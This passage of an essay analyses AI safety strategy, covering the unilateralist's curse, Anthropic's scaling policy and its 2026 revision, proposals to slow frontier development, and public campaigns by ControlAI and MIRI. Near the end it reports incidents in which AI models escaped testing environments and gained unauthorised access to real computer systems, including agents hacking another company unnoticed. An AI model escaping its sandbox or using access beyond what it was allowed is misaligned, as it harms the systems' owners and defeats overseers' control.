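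Repeated briefings resemble overfishing more than they resemble the unilateralist's curse. Each one uses up some of an official's time and patience, leaving less for everyone who wants a meeting later. Captains can overfish a lake even when they all know exactly how many fish are in it, because each keeps their whole catch but bears only part of the loss. The curse, by contrast, comes from errors in judging whether a step is good. If safety organisations are competing for officials' attention, being less confident in their own estimates will not help much. They would do better to share information about whom they are meeting and agree on who should approach which office.

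The unilateralist's curse applies more closely where one bad meeting could block access for years. An office that has never dealt with AI risk may judge everyone who works on it by the first person it meets. Omega raised this kind of concern about relationships that other groups had yet to form. The concern is reasonable, but Omega named no organisation that had lost such a relationship.

In a separate forum discussion of Conjecture's strategy, a commenter appealed more directly to the unilateralist's curse. Another participant had said that Conjecture needed to be somewhat adversarial to make its opposition to the AGI companies clear, but this could harm its own reasoning and eventually isolate it. The commenter thought a cooperative approach was safer. Conjecture was unusually pessimistic about the danger of AI and about solving the problem with existing methods, and the commenter thought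 this was a minority view, probably even among safety researchers. A minority, the commenter wrote, "shouldn't take unilateral action whose negative tail is disproportionately large" in the judgment of most reasonable people, meaning action that those people think could end very badly.

The commenter gave the example of an advertising campaign in which a group affiliated with Conjecture attacked AI safety efforts it considered too modest. The commenter expected such tactics to become riskier as the stakes rose, and advised Conjecture's supporters to test their pessimism with experiments and to talk often with reasonable people who disagreed.

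This is close to the principle of conformity, and it improves on Omega's version because it depends on both how many people object and how much harm they fear. It is harder to apply than it sounds, because many of the researchers who favoured cooperation may not have reached that view independently. Advertisements can embarrass other groups and damage relations with them, but their worst outcome may not be catastrophic.

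The argument can also be turned against the frontier labs. A reader of Omega's post found it ironic that effective altruists talk so much about the unilateralist's curse, since they had arguably caused its worst cases by supporting DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Building superintelligence has a far larger downside than lobbying against it. A rule that a minority should refrain from steps most reasonable people consider potentially disastrous may restrict those companies much more than it restricts Conjecture. It would still give Conjecture a reason to be careful, because a badly judged briefing can do harm even if others are more reckless.

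### After Conjecture

Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, continued his outreach after the critique. He was an invited speaker at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, although he publicly worried that it would fail to deal with AI that surpasses people. He has also testified before the Canadian House of Commons. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and which he had previously advised, to direct its work in the United States. Conjecture did not end with the turn to larger models that Omega had thought likely.

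The profile *Connor Leahy* on ControlAI's website lists the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the countries whose governments he has briefed. ControlAI also reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025. That count begins months before Leahy announced his move and does not separate members from staff.

The meetings suggest that Leahy's style did not make him generally unwelcome in government, although an official may attend a briefing without being convinced by it, and ControlAI has an interest in presenting its work as successful. They are weaker evidence about Omega's prediction that other organisations would find it harder to build relationships with officials. Testing that prediction would require accounts from groups that officials had turned away, or from the officials themselves.

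## Building the technology in the name of safety: Anthropic

Conjecture's leaders thought that anyone who feared superintelligence should oppose the companies trying to build it. Anthropic's founders shared that fear, but after leaving OpenAI they started such a company in 2021 because they believed that worried people should help develop the technology.

### The argument for building first

Anthropic justifies building powerful AI on the grounds that the technology is coming whatever any one company does, that it is better for careful developers to build it than careless ones, and that a company must work with the most advanced models to make them safe and to influence everyone else.

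Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) based its forecast of rapid progress on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers give them more data and computing power. Anthropic expected AI to match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, possibly within a decade. It wrote that it might prefer the change to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected.

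The forecast alone does not show that AI would arrive just as soon without Anthropic. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes a text attributed to the company that addresses this more directly. The text describes a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier so that less careful developers don't have it to themselves.

One reply is that Anthropic's founders have less right to treat the technology's arrival as inevitable because they are helping to bring it about. By Anthropic's own account, members of its founding team worked out scaling laws in 2019 and led the training of GPT-3.

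An episode from 2022 counts in Anthropic's favour. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished training its first Claude chatbot that year but kept it private because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that releasing it would set off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected it was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

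Anthropic joined the existing AI developers rather than replacing a careless one, so its effect on safety depends partly on whether an extra competitor makes the others more careful or only faster. In *Anthropic*, a critical note on Anthropic's 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay leaves out how other labs would respond. It also leaves out the incentives of the company's founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up. Anthropic did concede that its work on AI development might have biased its view of how fast AI would progress.

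Anthropic gave several reasons for working at the frontier. It said that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as training a model to follow a written set of principles, work only on large models, and researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to produce convincing evidence. Anthropic said its role in that case would be to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

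Anthropic admits in the essay that this creates a difficult trade-off, because research done for safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It said it therefore generally did not publish its work on making models more capable.

Amodei also hopes to influence competitors through what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), accepts that this happens but argues that the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, which encourages others to join both races. He adds that a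 company can set an example from second place.

This is a good objection to the third premise. A company can set an example without leading, as long as it is strong enough to compete for staff and customers. Yet by March 2024, according to TIME, Anthropic's Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available model. In September 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Anthropic and OpenAI as the two companies that dominated progress. Anthropic could answer that a leader has more room to slow down, but that only helps if it does slow down.

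Others object that Anthropic's existence makes building superintelligence look respectable. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as saying that if Anthropic is building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Shapira was debating Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

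### Does starting a lab fit the unilateralist's curse?

OpenAI began with similar reasoning. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI that December, as a non-profit. Anthropic followed about five years later, with each new lab giving the founders of the next one another competitor to worry about.

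Starting a frontier lab meets the basic conditions of the unilateralist's curse, since several groups could each do it alone and people who fear AI disagree about whether it helps. Suppose one more lab would make the world less safe, and ten capable teams each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them starts a lab is about 89%.

That figure understates the harm, because two of the ten would enter on average, and every new team adds to the pressure in a race.

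In the model, it also makes no difference who acts, but the case for building first depends on who does. A lab run by unusually careful people might do good where a typical one would do harm. But founders are poor judges of whether they are those people, and if five labs each justify their existence by claiming to be the most careful, at least four are wrong.

Anthropic's founders had better evidence than most, since they had worked inside the company they were leaving. Unlike the agents in the model, they also stood to gain money and influence. The unilateralist's curse describes the founding of a succession of safety-minded labs fairly well, but it cannot show that founding any particular one was a mistake, which depends largely on whether the lab would slow down when it mattered.

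### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels loosely based on the American system for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). It placed the models of the time at level 2. A level 3 model would either substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, directly caused by a model.

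Each level required stricter safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build models for which it could not yet meet those requirements. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months and each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model unexpectedly became dangerous during training, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

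In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, this would not make it acceptable for its own models to do so. The company said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It could loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

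In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe how the second version of the policy widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to make a significant effort to persuade the American government to regulate the risk. In principle, all of Anthropic's commitments had become conditional on what competitors did.

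Many people nevertheless thought the promise was absolute, and Anthropic had encouraged this belief. In a statement for the British AI Safety Summit in 2023, the company said that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, it would not deploy that system or train more powerful models until safeguards were in place.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to the policy within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. They add that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Inside Anthropic, the policy led staff to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company activated with other level 3 safeguards in May 2025. These measures are the best evidence for the race to the top, although none required a company to stop building more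 capable models.

### Why Anthropic dropped it

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits the commitment to pause. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards. But the old policy had also required it to protect the weights of more capable models from theft by governments, and the new version only recommends this to the industry.

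Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so government action on safety was slow. A single company might also be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. The think tank RAND had concluded that defending model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

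In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. If it goes ahead with a model it considers highly risky, it must explain why.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had argued for it for about a year, gives a blunter account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself. He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, potentially for years. He also says staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, because any other finding could have been extremely damaging to the company. He does not think they made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

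Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have worked as an alarm. Anthropic had turned on its level 3 safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks that a company that stopped during it would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. He accepts that a lone pause might one day be the best option, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

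Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the competitive argument to TIME, saying the company felt that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. In the same week, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The timing attracted attention, but Karnofsky's account suggests that the rewrite had begun much earlier.

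In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but came to see the change more favourably. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it until it matters and then invoke an exception. They had never thought a pause likely, but they point out that one would have been a credible sign of danger, while a report that calls a risk unacceptable and then justifies taking it will not get the same response. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

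Karnofsky says Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepts part of the blame on its behalf for the impression that it had committed to pause even if no one else did. The charge that Anthropic misled people is therefore stronger than the charge that it acted unilaterally. A company that withdraws a promise to restrain itself does not make a decision for anyone else, although it may disappoint people who supported, worked for or copied it because of the promise.

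The reasons for the change also weaken the original case for building first. In 2023 Anthropic had said that only frontier models could provide convincing evidence of danger. By 2026 it had those models, but the evidence on biological weapons was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time each long study ended. If competitors would ignore a pause, the race to the top probably works only for measures that require little sacrifice from them. Filters against weapons advice spread through the industry, but a halt that required a large sacrifice would be much harder to spread by example.

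Karnofsky answers that cheap measures still reduce risk, and that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. This is a reasonable but more modest justification for joining the race than the one Anthropic gave in 2023. Williams and Freund conclude from the company's argument that, if only collective action can keep the risk low, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation.

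### Calls for a shared slowdown

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked for collective action. It warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

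The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not ask for a pause, or for their own employers to stop first. The statement fits Bostrom and colleagues' advice quite well, since it calls for a way for everyone to decide together and binds nobody in the meantime. It also left the signatories free to continue the work they were worried about.

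In September, shortly after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn attention to safety, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then seek an agreement with the rest of the world, including China.

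Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto, and OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. Mowshowitz says that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". These reactions complicate Karnofsky's February claim that some competitors would see another company's pause as an opportunity. The heads of the main rival labs now said they favoured slowing down together, though they risked little by saying so while both governments were opposed.

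### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down a little by itself. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

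Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI developers. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong about safety in time to stop.

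Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI development speeds up as AI does more of the research. The model projects when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating AI research. Because its inputs are uncertain, it produces a wide range of possible dates. The estimate is the median shift in those dates caused by the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

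The six-week delay slows progress by only a few days because it postpones one training run while the rest of the research continues. Staff can still run experiments and develop better training methods with existing models, then use what they learn when the run begins. Shortly beforehand, METR, an independent non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

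Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make future models more capable. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect than the six-week delay. In the forecasting model, applying the rule throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait in their title is the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require. Even a 60-day wait would have a limited effect, because researchers would continue working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

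Both forecasts rely on one model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. They also estimate only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious security weakness, the benefit could far outweigh two or three days of slower progress.

Outsiders will find it hard to verify Anthropic's training delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post adds that Anthropic's stock market filing in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Its author believes the delay happened, since false statements to investors carry legal risk, but doubts that it was much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had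 to buy them that day.

### Why one lab's pause is not a veto

A lab that pauses alone stops only itself, so this is not a spoiler case. Its competitors can continue, hire its staff and sell to its customers. It would need their agreement, a law, or something like a pivotal act to halt them. The unilateralist's curse therefore gives little reason to worry about labs that pause too readily. It gives more reason to worry about overly optimistic labs, which can impose a dangerous model on the rest of the field.

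An industry-wide pause, by contrast, needs every lab to take part, so any lab that carries on can spoil it. If each of five labs independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to stop, the chance that all five would agree would be only about 33%. Anthropic's decision to abandon a promise that had sounded unconditional makes sense to someone who expects at least one lab to refuse. But if every lab waits for the others, all five may keep going even if they would all prefer to stop.

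In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. Karnofsky denies that this describes the AI race, because he thinks some companies do not want a general slowdown. If he is right, a conditional offer to stop would achieve nothing until those companies changed their minds or a government forced them to stop. If he is wrong, such an offer could be valuable, provided outsiders could check whether each lab was keeping to it. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could eventually do some of that checking.

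If the most careful lab pauses alone for long enough, a less careful one takes the lead, and the lab that paused may lose the money and staff it needs for safety research. This is Anthropic's main reason for rejecting a long unilateral pause. The objection is weaker for short delays, because a company with a lead of a few months can delay briefly and stay ahead.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has over China. If so, neither a company nor a country can gain enough time alone, though either could move first while it tries to persuade the others.

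## Public campaigning for a halt and its effect on other groups

MIRI and ControlAI want governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and they warn publicly that it could cause human extinction. Critics of outspoken groups predict that such alarm will damage the whole field's credibility with officials. Omega made a similar charge against Conjecture in 2023 with little evidence. ControlAI alone has since put the warning to hundreds of legislators, but the legislators' responses show whether the message persuades people, not how it affects other groups. A campaign could win many supporters and still make officials less willing to meet anyone else.

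### MIRI's book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it, and that governments should agree to halt the work. Publishing the book was dissent, because they speak for themselves in it and readers can reject it. So other groups could reasonably complain only about side effects.

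Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the campaign, reports that the book convinced Representative Greg Casar of the danger before the events of 2026 made the subject urgent in Washington.

A talk can also change minds, at least among people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience that heard a talk on existential risk from AI, followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. However, the audience was not typical of the public, since its median estimate was already 50% before the talk.

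### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI meets legislators individually to warn them about the threat from AI. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, describes the campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group had no contacts in Parliament when it started in the autumn of 2024. By February 2026 she had held more than 150 meetings, including 140 introductory briefings. Legislators attended 126 of these, and the other 14 were with staff only. About two-fifths of the sample were MPs, a third were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

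ControlAI asks each legislator to support a short statement. Supporters affirm that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The staffers and MPs who first saw this text knew Parliament well, and they told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Critics made much the same prediction. But more than 100 legislators had signed by February 2026, and 125 by 5 May.

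The statement asks for regulation and does not mention a ban, so its 125 signatures do not amount to votes for a halt. ControlAI raises the case for prohibition as its conversations with legislators develop. García Martínez reports that some MPs called for a prohibition in December 2025, and that the House of Lords debated an international moratorium the following month.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an EA Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, compares the campaign with eight others and ranks its speed of recruitment at or near the top. Roughly 48.5% of the previously uncommitted politicians who met with ControlAI went on to sign.

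That figure leaves out politicians who signed by email or before a meeting began. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI are also probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

The comparison is less favourable when limited to MPs. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, so about 46 were MPs. The monthly rates here are calculated from the post's figures.

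| Campaign | MPs who signed | Duration | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | about 5½ years | 3 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | about 12 months | 7 |
| The Big Ask (climate change law) | 412 | 3½ years | 10 |

The other three campaigns had an easier start. Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and most of the public already wanted an EU referendum when the People's Pledge launched. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI kept pace with Zero Hour on an unfamiliar subject with about three people working on it, which was a considerable achievement.

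The campaign has had less effect on policy. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI advised on it and 11 MPs sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May. In July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the House of Lords, as leading the push through ControlAI. ControlAI had about one documented meeting with a minister, while the AI industry and its allies had at least 530 over a similar period.

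Almost all of this evidence comes from interested parties. García Martínez works for ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they recommend giving ControlAI more money. They declare this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft. The claim that legislators signed is harder to dispute than the explanation of why they did, because a legislator who had not signed could say so.

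García Martínez's account of how she handles criticism is more worrying. She changes minor points readily but wants much more evidence before she changes a message she cares about deeply. That served her well when staffers objected to the word "extinction". It could also make ControlAI slow to notice damage to other groups, which might be told only that an official was busy. Her other rules are reassuring. She advises campaigners to give every party the same message, be open about how certain they are, and admit when a question is outside their expertise.

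### The extinction message and the public

Extinction is a much weaker message for getting ordinary people to act. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to learn which of AI's harms move people from concern to action, as it explains in *The data center fight is going global* (Waging Nonviolence, 2026). The lab tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction, and measured participants' willingness to act after they read about a harm.

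On the lab's index, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction, in last place, 14. The scores compare messages with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which suggests that the trial measured more than idle agreement. The lab had also registered its design in advance, which left it less room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

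Social Change Lab had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. It proposed to find messages that AI safety campaigners could use in its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. But its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, so a sceptic might want someone else to replicate the result for environmental harm.

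*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) independently supports the result on extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. They recommend that campaigners talk about harms closer to people's lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

These results are compatible with ControlAI's success in Parliament. A legislator in a briefing can ask questions and receives a specific request, whereas someone reading a short text about extinction may see nothing useful to do. García Martínez began raising practical next steps earlier in her meetings after one parliamentarian complained that he could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do.

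The trial gives campaigners who want a mass movement a reason to choose arguments other than extinction, but it did not measure whether hearing about extinction made people trust other safety groups less.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested a related fear, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more afraid of one, but still worried more about problems such as bias and job losses. This is good news for groups that work on those problems, although ministers' time and newspaper coverage are harder to keep than readers' concern.

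### Coxon's resignation and the rush for meetings

Attention to extinction risk rose sharply on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he no longer gained from raising the company's value. His thread had more than 115 million views by the next day.

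Some of his former colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models a relatively low risk. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the thread "highly concerning", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Senator Bernie Sanders, at the other end of the political spectrum, gave a similar warning. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with bringing three senators with opposing views on AI behind the same bill.

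Soares told the magazine Intelligencer, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention in Washington, but that a recent meeting he had planned with one representative grew until about six had come through the room, asking basic questions such as "How much time do we have?" Soares has an interest in presenting his campaign as influential, and six is a small share of the 435 members of the House. Still, the episode is the opposite of what the critics predicted, because when lawmakers became worried, they sought out someone whose warnings are among the most alarming in the field.

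Public opinion changed less than might be expected from the number of views. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, estimated that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of 1,277 American adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was about as large, the rise could be due to chance alone. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* describes AI as an issue that worries most people but is not one of their top priorities.

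### Why the cause is hard to establish

Coxon resigned a few weeks after announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic had added to people's worries. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* recounts that both companies announced that summer, within about a week of each other, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and neither company noticed at first.

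Lawmakers reacted to these incidents and the resignation together. Representative Lori Trahan, for example, mentioned departing researchers and escaping models in the same sentence when she called on Congress to act. Amodei's essay on slowing down followed within days. Any or all of these events could explain why Soares's meeting room was full.

MIRI's supporters argue, plausibly, that the book helped because a lawmaker who had already read an argument that AI could escape human control would understand an incident of this kind differently from one who had not. But if the argument mattered only because the incident happened, and the incident alarmed people partly because they knew the argument, nobody can divide the credit between the book and the incident.

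The British signatures are better evidence that campaigning works, because ControlAI collected all 125 before that summer. However, García Martínez acknowledges that the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development also had an influence. A fairer test would check whether legislators whom ControlAI had briefed before the incidents were more likely to act afterwards than similar legislators it had not briefed.

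### The backlash

Hostility towards safety groups also grew after Coxon's resignation. Johnston (2026) analysed more than 10,000 posts on X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the online publication Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to find dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", while others linked AI safety to the "woke left" or criticised METR. All nine lines of attack became much more common immediately after the resignation.

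Johnston traces much of this activity to accounts connected with the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future. Other prominent critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were left-wing writers who dismiss safety fears as corporate hype. Johnston sympathises with the safety groups, although he concedes that many are well funded and deserve scrutiny. Because he selected accounts already making these attacks, his figures cannot measure their share of the wider debate. People with similar interests may also post similar things in the same week without anyone organising them.

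President Trump also posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". This is the most serious evidence of political damage, since a president can do more than any legislator to exclude safety groups from policymaking. But Trump already favoured fast AI development, so the campaigners may have had little goodwill to lose. The industry had also begun to act politically before Coxon did. Months earlier, García Martínez cited reports that technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into two super PACs, American political groups that can spend without limit on elections.

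A more lasting harm would be for AI safety to become one party's cause. A mid-September Politico poll of 2,064 American adults showed signs of a divide. *Poll* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that 58% of those on the left wanted a pause in AI development, compared with 44% of those on the right. Even on the right, slightly more people wanted a pause than wanted development to continue unabated (40%). The poll may have been taken too early to show any effect of Trump's post.

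### What happened to other groups

The critics' prediction was about organisations that had not raised the alarm themselves, and those organisations seem to have gained access to legislatures. That autumn, Chris Painter, the president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. Both organisations test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and neither is mainly a campaign group. Mowshowitz quotes a viewer who thought the senators from both parties understood the subject well. The campaigns may deserve little credit for the hearing, since it was about the kind of incident that had occurred that summer, but they had not made such witnesses unwelcome.

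In Canada, ControlAI claims to have helped others more directly. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. These witnesses broadly share ControlAI's alarm, so their invitations are weaker evidence of how more moderate groups would fare.

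ControlAI's experience in Britain also counts against the idea that each briefing leaves officials with less patience for the next. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to recruit. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began to introduce her to colleagues, and meetings became easier to get. Other groups could benefit from this interest, although a legislator who has met ControlAI might feel that one briefing on the subject is enough.

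The best evidence of harm to an uninvolved group is the criticism of METR. But Johnston thinks that Amodei's essay probably drew the attackers' attention to METR, in which case a frontier lab's chief executive caused the problem, not the campaigners. Attacks on effective altruism spread the damage more widely because the AI safety field has close ties to that movement. However, Johnston counted posts and did not report any cancelled meetings or lost grants.

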